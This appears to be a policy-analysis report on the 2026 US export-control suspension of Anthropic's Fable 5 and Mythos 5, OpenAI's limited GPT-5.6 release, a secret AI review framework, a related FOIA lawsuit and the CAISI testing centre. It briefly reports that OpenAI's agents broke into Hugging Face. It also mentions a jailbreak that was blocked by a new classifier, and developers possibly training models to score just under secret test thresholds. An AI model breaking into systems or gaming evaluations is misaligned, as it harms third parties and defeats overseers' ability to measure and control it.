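Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was of this kind. He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is § 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows the government to require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia.

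Neither ground makes clear what the export is. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out three possibilities. An example is a Canadian programmer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to repair some code.

- **The weights.** Rozenshtein finds these the easiest to call technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when the programmer sends her question. A control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people who might fix the jailbreak.
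- **The output.** The repaired code does travel to Toronto. If the model had instead written out the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that text might count as technology. Very few answers are like that, however.
- **The access.** On this theory, Anthropic exports something whenever it lets the programmer use the model, whatever she asks. Only this theory supports a ban on all foreign use, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

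BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, so long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. This suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

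Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the word "release" more closely. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay suggests Commerce might respond by citing distillation, in which a competitor puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can reverse-engineer the program from it.

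The letter's publication also weakened the output theory. In the letter, Lutnick had named the two models rather than a category of dangerous output, and had not identified the controlled items that the models would help someone build. Rozenshtein had called the legal framework "facially plausible" the day before it was published, without having seen the text.

Another weakness is that § 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the directive also covered people elsewhere, such as a dentist in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A defender could reasonably argue that a broad ban is more practical, because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily sign up under a Norwegian name, but that doesn't show that the regulation permits such a ban.

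The government had not tried this before, partly because its AI export controls had focused on chips. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the controls to some model weights, but not to the use of a model over the internet. Trump's BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025, including the control category that would have best fit Anthropic's weights.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". He seems right about the ban on access, though a narrower order covering the weights might well have survived a legal challenge.

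Other critics accept that the government needs some power to act but object to its use of export control. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls it the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration. Speed is also the best argument for using it. If a jailbreak really had given the public a tool for attacking banks, months of rulemaking would have been too slow, and a mistaken suspension is easier to reverse than a successful attack. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

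### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, what evidence the decision was based on, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the steps the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public.

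Kessler partly answered this in July, saying that Commerce had carried out no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require one. This is fair for the ground based on § 744.22, because such letters are an established tool under the regulations. It does not settle the other ground, because the Act has its own procedure for emerging technologies.

Legion LegalTech sued in Washington on 23 June to have the directive set aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, in which Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded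 its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The Harvard essay reports a further argument, that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors during the suspension. It dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. That was reasonable for Legion, but it left the main question without a ruling. BIS could use the same theory again, and another 18-day order would probably also end before a judge could decide on it.

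### Federal agencies during the shutdown

Some federal staff lost access along with everyone else. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said parts of the NSA could no longer use Mythos 5. One of them said the agency might still have earlier versions under previous arrangements. The Economist's defence editor, citing a US official, wrote that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to test them, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing.

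The directive did not name Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had announced in April, and some of the roughly 200 organisations using it kept their access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, relaying a Bloomberg report, includes the US government among the 200 but names only Cisco and the security company Dragos as having kept access. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep the model. Some agencies therefore probably kept the older model but lost the newer one, though the evidence does not show which agencies.

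This outcome fits badly with the second reason officials gave for the order. They wanted the models locked down while the government hardened its defences, but some of the people doing that work lost the newest model in the shutdown. The directive did not require cutting off the NSA, since it restricted foreigners and the NSA employs only US citizens. The NSA probably lost access because Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 for everyone on a Friday night and had no quick way to make exceptions.

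### The terms of the return

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

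Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless coding requests. Officials accepted much less than they had earlier demanded. According to Herrera and Nolan, they had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

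In a third letter, reported by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic separately promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to supply computing power and staff for joint research.

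Executive Order 14409 had only invited developers to cooperate. Four weeks after Trump signed it, Anthropic had made commitments about models it had not yet built, and some of those commitments carried an explicit penalty. Commerce created these obligations through letters, without a statute or a public rule. After the formal controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, so it still could not decide on its own which customers got the model.

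### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown the models to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, released them first to a few "trusted partners". According to the announcement, quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI had told officials who these partners were. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and the best way to make the models more widely available within weeks. OpenAI made them generally available on 9 July.

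Protect Democracy describes the partners as government-vetted and notes that the arrangement was not based on any public order. OpenAI claimed less in its announcement, which does not state whether officials rejected anyone. A company can tell officials who its customers are without letting them choose. OpenAI also did not present the arrangement as a good permanent system, and Axios reports that the company said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

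No evidence has emerged that officials threatened OpenAI, but they had little need to. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models after reportedly turning down a request. It may also have agreed for its own reasons, such as to avoid blame if GPT-5.6 contributed to an attack, or to gain a say in the framework officials were writing.

The request is relevant to the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Pete Hegseth had celebrated the directive. The GPT-5.6 request shows that the administration was also willing to hold back a company it had better relations with, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic got a legal order. Officials would say that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic refused. Timing may have mattered too, since OpenAI was asked before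 its launch and could limit the release with little disruption, whereas Anthropic would have had to withdraw a product people were already using.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which several agencies work with AI companies to find and fix software flaws using frontier models. Executive Order 14409 had called for such a body, and Anthropic had promised in June to take part. Without a clearinghouse, if three companies' models find the same flaw in a program that controls water pumps, the program's maker may get three reports or none, and nobody decides whether that repair should come before others.

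The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information this way from liability and from disclosure of what they report. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. Protect Democracy quotes a senior official admitting that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

The government can collect reports of flaws without controlling who may use the models. But on 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations got frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, reportedly needed government approval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report and links the change to Gold Eagle.

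The claim is plausible because officials had already intervened in decisions about access. They objected to an expansion of Glasswing in April, later approved the list of 111 organisations, and controlled the Mythos 5 annex in June. Constantin therefore oversimplifies in writing that the companies had made these decisions themselves until July. The change in July was that approval reportedly became a regular practice for both companies.

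The White House answered that participation was voluntary. CNBC's sources disagreed, but both accounts can be true if "participation" refers to the developer. Anthropic might be free to stay out of the arrangement but need approval for each partner once it joined. A bank that wanted Mythos 5 would have no choice either way.

Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Kessler's testimony, reported on the same day as the CNBC story, raises doubts about how "voluntary" the order's pathway is. A congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway.

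There is much less evidence on partner approval after July. In its filing of 1 September, Protect Democracy asserted, without naming any, that new frontier models were then going through the unpublished review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The public record does not show whether officials approved the model's first users or only learned who they were.

### An order and a request compared

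| | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day from Jassy's call to the shutdown | Limited from launch; date of the request unknown |
| Duration | 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | 13 days until general release |
| Reasons | Two legal grounds, but no details of the danger | None from the government in public |
| Legal remedy | A licence application or a lawsuit | No public order to challenge |
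| Public record | Three letters that journalists obtained or saw; an undisclosed list of partners | OpenAI's announcement; an undisclosed list of partners |

The order did far more damage because it interrupted the work of people who had built products on Fable 5, but it was also easier to contest. Legion could challenge a specific document and point to the date its access ended, and members of Congress could ask about specific sections of a statute. The government did not publish any of Lutnick's letters itself, but they were written documents that journalists could obtain.

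A request leaves much less to examine. If officials had asked OpenAI to drop a hospital-software company from the first group of GPT-5.6 users, that company would probably have heard only that it was not on the list. It would not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House, and a judge would first have had to decide whether the government had acted. The developer is also unlikely to sue on its customer's behalf, since it agreed to the request and will need the government's goodwill for its next release.

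## The lawsuit over the framework's secrecy

An organisation that wants to contest a refusal of access needs to know the rules and who applied them. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, tried to get those rules under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and gives agencies nine grounds for refusing. By the end of October 2026, the government had cited four of these grounds to withhold every record it had found about the review framework.

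### From the request to the refusal

On 7 August, four days after the White House announced that the framework was finished, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to four agencies: ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and BIS, the export-control office. The group's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's text, the companies involved or considered, and the legal authority for it. It also covers the equivalent records about Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

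The group also asked the agencies to put its request ahead of others. FOIA allows this when the requester's main work is informing the public and the matter is urgent. An agency has ten days to decide whether to grant this priority. ONCD wrote on 17 August that it would need more than the usual 20 working days "due to limited resources". According to Protect Democracy's later court memorandum, the science office asked the group to deliver the request another way, and BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge it in time.

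The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) was probably short of staff. Its *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) lists a backlog of 144 requests, and its *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) mentions a single full-time contract specialist who helps its lawyers with FOIA requests. But FOIA has a fast track because agencies have backlogs, and the main document the group wanted was seven pages long and a week old.

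Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. It asked a judge to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. The group admitted that judges rarely grant such orders in FOIA cases. It cited exceptions in which judges wanted the records released in time for a public debate, including a case about the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping, on which Congress was holding hearings at the time.

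The group chose 30 September because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Gold Eagle relies on, was due to expire that day. The Senate had already voted to extend the Act to 11 December, which weakened this argument. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) makes the stronger argument that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so officials would apply the secret rules several more times before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

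Protect Democracy wrote on its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that officials had set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". In its complaint, the group was more careful, alleging only that the government had not specified a statutory basis, which is easier to defend. Officials need little authority to invite companies to cooperate, but much more to stop a company from supplying a customer.

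The two sides reached an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives a detailed account of what followed. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- the Gold Eagle terms that officials had given to AI companies
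- the documents identifying "trusted partners"
- records of the legal authority for both programmes

It thereby gave up its broader request for records naming every company that had joined, or been considered for, either programme.

On 30 October ONCD replied for all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had refused despite the September agreement. But Bot Mutiny's description of the agreement includes no promise to release anything, so the government may have complied with it by searching and giving its reasons.

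### What the index lists

A requester can't easily challenge the withholding of a document it has never seen, so in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) the federal appeals court in Washington required agencies to list what they withhold. Each entry in this list, called a Vaughn index, describes a record, names the exemption and gives a reason, without revealing the contents. The requester can then dispute particular entries, and a judge can ask to read the documents in private.

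Protect Democracy had asked for such an index in August, and ONCD sent one with its letter. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's account of the index.

| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records telling AI companies which trusted partners were cleared (e-mails and one Commerce Department letter) | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

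The 28 partner records are the most informative entries because they are the government's own evidence that officials cleared individual customers. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced the limited release of GPT-5.6. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that week that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In explaining why it withheld these records, the government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. Apparently the companies proposed customers and officials decided which to clear.

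A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. That could be literally true, because clearing a customer is different from approving a release, but the practice went beyond receiving a list of names. It began more than a month before the framework was finished and continued until at least 17 September, after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. The index, as Bot Mutiny describes it, does not identify the models or companies.

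The Commerce letter may be the one Howard Lutnick sent on 26 June, which Mayer Brown describes as exempting "certain trusted partners" from the export controls on Mythos 5. The date and subject fit, but no published source confirms that they are the same letter. If they are, the government is withholding in full a document that journalists have already quoted, although a leak does not usually oblige an agency to release its own copy.

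The draft executive order is a strange record to cite as the one covering legal authority, because a superseded draft authorises nothing. It dates from three days after Trump cancelled the first signing, and the order he signed on 2 June replaced it. It was presumably cited because it includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows.

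The agencies may have no separate legal memo on either programme, or their search may have missed one. They may also believe the signed order gives them all the authority they need. That would be reasonable for a voluntary review, but it would not explain what allows officials to refuse a company's customer, if a refusal has any legal force.

Bot Mutiny found no record in the index described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. Either the agencies never gave companies written terms or the search did not find them. The index also has no separate entry for the criteria officials use to choose partners. The order provides none, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out, so any written criteria are probably in the framework's seven pages.

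### The four exemptions

In a FOIA case, the agency must justify withholding a record, and the judge decides the question afresh. In another FOIA case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado said that courts usually read the Act in favour of disclosure and its exemptions narrowly. An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the parts it may withhold. To use most exemptions, it must reasonably foresee that disclosure would cause harm. ONCD reported in March that it confirms in its reply letters that it has considered this test.

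**Exemption 1** protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. The government says it covers the framework and the partner records, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage". On 3 August, however, a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been imprecise, or only part of the document may be classified. Officials may also have classified it later, since the rules allow them to classify a document after someone has requested it, under stricter conditions. If the framework was already classified when officials went through it with companies on 4 August, they could lawfully have shown the classified parts only to people with security clearances.

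**Exemption 3** covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. To withhold the framework and the partner records, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. A report that hackers are exploiting a flaw in hospital software would qualify. It is hard to see how a government rulebook would, and a list of customers does not clearly qualify either.

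The government can't rely on its classification claim to fill this gap. In a 2025 case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the same Washington court could ask much the same question under Exemptions 1 and 3, because the statute in that case protected intelligence sources and methods (Justice Department's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI*). But the 2015 Act protects something different. Protect Democracy wanted the records partly so that Congress could decide whether to renew that Act.

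**Exemption 4** protects confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside, and the agencies claim it only for the partner records. Customer lists are a standard example, so this is the government's best ground for withholding names. Officials wrote the e-mails, which is probably why the agencies stress in the index that the names come from lists supplied to ONCD. If the records include names that a company has already announced, such as the eleven Glasswing partners Anthropic announced in April, the exemption is harder to apply to them. It also doesn't obviously cover the date of an e-mail or the number of partners the e-mail clears.

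**Exemption 5** covers documents shared within or between agencies if they would be privileged in a lawsuit. The government's letter mentions the privileges for presidential communications, discussion before a decision, and lawyers' advice to clients. The draft order fits this exemption very well because it was unfinished, went to the president for a decision, and contains legal discussion.

The framework fits much less well, because it was finished and officials had shared it with the companies it was meant for. The government's best reply would be that the presidential communications privilege can cover final documents as well as drafts. But that privilege exists so that advisers can speak frankly to the president, and instructions for AI companies do not seem to be frank advice.

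The refusal by the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) to release even part of a record is the hardest part of its position to accept. ONCD could black out the partners' names in an e-mail and leave the date, the sender and any conditions of access. Any passage in the framework that repeats the 30-day limit from the published order can't be secret. ONCD affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure" in its first proposed FOIA rules, published in March 2026 as *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*.

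Judges often defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case, so the government may still win even if its claims look weak. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

### Reasons for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Together with the reasons given in the index, this suggests a fairly strong argument for secrecy. The argument depends on the claims that thresholds are useful to adversaries, that partner lists show attackers whom to target, and that companies will share less if they fear exposure.

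The claim about thresholds is true. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tests which kinds of attack American officials worry about and which they have overlooked. But Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that it was not asking for the benchmark or the thresholds.

The executive order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) likewise describes only the benchmark as "classified." If a threshold appears in the seven pages, officials can delete it.

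Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems are public. This comparison is less damaging to the White House than it looks, because the EU's best-known threshold for powerful models is a number of computing operations used in training, and an attacker learns very little from it.

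The second claim, about targets, is the best reason for withholding anything in the index. Every organisation with early access gives outsiders another way to reach the model, and a published list would help them find the weakest, such as a small water company. This risk is serious while few organisations have the model, but it falls sharply once the developer sells the model to everyone, because outsiders can then buy access instead of stealing it. By the time ONCD replied in October, GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for more than three months, so the security reason for hiding the names of its first users was much weaker. The commercial reason remained, since OpenAI might not want competitors to see its customer list.

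A secret list can also hide favouritism. In its August request, Protect Democracy cited a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close personal interest in companies' donations, and raised the concern that money could affect which AI companies get favourable treatment. It offered no evidence that money had affected partner clearances. But while the names and criteria are secret, outsiders can't test the suspicion and an innocent administration can't easily refute it.

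The claim that companies will share less also has some force, because the review is voluntary and a developer that fears a leak can stay away. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the order makes early access subject to "appropriate confidentiality". Model weights, test results and unannounced release dates need that protection. The framework's text contains no secrets of that kind, because officials showed it to competing developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing it might even bring in more developers, since some smaller ones were reportedly unsure what they would be agreeing to.

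Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. Other developers could learn from both, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. This is a good argument for publishing the kinds of risk the review covers, but not the tests themselves, because developers could then train their models to pass them.

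*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the order and the June export directive as moving the question of who may use these models out of open politics and into national security. The exemptions illustrate this shift, since the government has cited national security as a reason to withhold 29 of the 30 records. A dispute over who gets a commercial product would normally involve public rules and named customers.

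### The coalition's letter

On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework. They conceded that the government may have good reasons to withhold "some portions", but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details to be public. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and enable regulatory capture, in which an industry steers public policy towards its own interests. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own AI laws.

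Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, notes that the letter's signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to the consumer groups Public Citizen and Free Press. These groups would probably disagree about how strict the review should be. An R Street fellow had already called it a licensing regime in disguise, while the consumer groups generally favour more regulation. The signatories avoided that disagreement by asking only for publication. Their letter had no legal force, and seven weeks later the government withheld even the portions the coalition had thought safe to release.

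### What could be published at little risk

Much of the missing information would be of no use to a hacker and would not expose anyone's customers:

- **Legal authority.** The names of the statutes that officials rely on for the review and for Gold Eagle. The government could state these without releasing any lawyer's advice.
- **Procedure.** Whom a developer should contact, which offices review the model, who may use it during the 30 days, and when that access ends. The companies at the August meeting have presumably seen most of this.
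- **Partner criteria.** What an organisation must show to get early access, and whether it can appeal if officials turn it down.
- **Totals.** How many models officials have reviewed, how long each review took, and how many partners they cleared or refused.
- **Gold Eagle terms.** What participants agree to share and what legal protection they receive in return.

Officials should report totals in broad categories such as energy or banking, because reporting that they had cleared one dam operator in Montana would effectively identify it. The government could publish partners' names later, once a model is on general sale and the companies agree. Until then, an inspector general or a congressional committee could check the full list, which would give some protection against favouritism without revealing possible targets to attackers.

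## The US testing centre and its independence from the White House

CAISI, a small civilian office within NIST, was testing unreleased AI models before officials wrote the unpublished review framework, and it used to publish some of its findings. In 2026 it lost two directors, largely stopped publishing, and became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

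### How the centre tests a model

CAISI gets unreleased American models through voluntary agreements with their developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

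The developer gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's staff measure what the model can do in areas that matter to national security, such as hacking and biological weapons. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. If the testers find, for example, that a model without its refusals can take over a simulated hospital network in six of twenty tries, they can tell the developer which methods worked. The developer can then train the public version to refuse requests for such attacks, or release it unchanged. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements".

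By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, which NIST did not name. The public assessments listed in NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* are of Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NDTV notes that CAISI has revealed little about its methods. Outside researchers can download a Chinese open model and try to repeat the test, but they cannot do this with an unreleased American model.

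Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). AP puts that at about an eighth of what the centre's British counterpart gets.

### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left four days later. The White House asked him to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

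Some officials attributed the dismissal to the feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. There is a reasonable case against putting a company's former employee in charge of testing its models and its competitors' models. But officials could have raised that concern before appointing him, and the usual remedy would have been to keep him out of decisions about Anthropic.

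Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, though NIST had called him simply "CAISI Director" in May. Some reports suggested that the White House had forced him out too, but the evidence for that is much weaker than in Burns's case. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

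### The halt to public reports

Officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. They also said that White House officials had made CAISI take down its announcement of the three new agreements in May. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government.

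Despite the halt, NIST posted a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which CAISI and its British counterpart had tested. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The British could have published their own results, so withholding the American results would have achieved little. Officials may also have found the report easy to approve because it criticised a Chinese company, but one report is not enough to show that they chose what to publish on that basis.

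Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in a letter on 13 August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to research that subject and publish "as appropriate".

The stated reason for the halt was temporary, but the halt continued after officials finished the framework on about 1 August. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Officials were still putting the framework into practice in September and could say that this work was continuing, but that reason has no end date and doesn't explain why an assessment of a model already on sale has to wait.

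The instruction also divided the industry's usual allies. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power and publicly called for it to get more resources. That is good evidence that a leading developer found the centre competent, but OpenAI also had reason to prefer a civilian tester with no power to stop releases, since security agencies might delay them. David Sacks again warned about delays, regardless of who ran the tests.

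### The informal line to the White House

AP published its account of the new reporting arrangement on 8 November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The full story, which appears as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, relies on two unnamed former officials who knew about the continuing discussions, and it doesn't identify the White House office. The evidence is therefore modest, though it fits with the June halt, when a White House official told the centre what not to publish.

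The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and its reply neither confirmed nor denied the reporting arrangement. The White House said Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

Critics told AP that officials could alter findings or mute them to please the industry. The June instruction is fairly good evidence that officials can withhold findings. No source reports that anyone has altered one, but this would be harder to detect, because readers can notice that a regular report is missing but not that a sentence has been changed. If testers wrote that a model "can take over a power company's network without human help", an official could add "under some conditions", which might well be true but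 would make the result sound much less alarming. The only person to object on the testers' behalf would be an acting director who already runs a whole agency.

Public access to records depends heavily on which office holds them. Test results at NIST are agency records, so FOIA covers them even if NIST sends a copy to the White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) must also answer FOIA requests, although it withheld every page that Protect Democracy asked for. But in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or units whose only function is to advise him.

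If one of those advisers e-mailed a tester at NIST, someone could still request the e-mail from NIST. The government might argue that the message was part of a confidential discussion before a decision, one of the grounds it used to withhold the framework. A phone call might leave no record to request, which is the main problem with an informal arrangement.

Congress can question Commerce officials, as a House committee did with Jeffrey Kessler over export controls in July. The heads of NIST and ONCD hold Senate-confirmed posts, and officials in such posts normally testify, but presidents of both parties have claimed that their close advisers cannot be forced to. If a tester's report were changed, a committee might therefore be unable to make an adviser explain why, even if the tester told it what she had written.

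### The case for presidential direction

The law gives CAISI little independence, although AP calls it an independent division. It is part of NIST, whose director answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. FedScoop notes that Congress has never formally authorised the centre. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and voters can hold him responsible for how his staff use it. On one view, career testers therefore have no right to keep their findings from the White House or to decide alone when to publish them.

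Coordination could also save time. Under the executive order, several departments may need to assess a model within 30 days, and they gain nothing by running the same tests separately. Some officials complained in June that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Other people told AP that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it could use.

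These are good arguments for giving the president the results and letting him decide how to respond, but not for letting his staff edit the results, because how often a model broke into a test network does not depend on policy. AP's comparison with car safety is useful because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is also part of the executive branch, yet it crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

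Private evaluators can't easily replace an independent government tester. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside firms that vet their safety practices, but the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked AP what role government testing would have if companies chose their own evaluators. Developers can't dismiss a government tester, but that advantage matters less if officials close to the developers can keep the tester's results private.

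### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026, days after technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) prints the whole post. It names four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
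- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic
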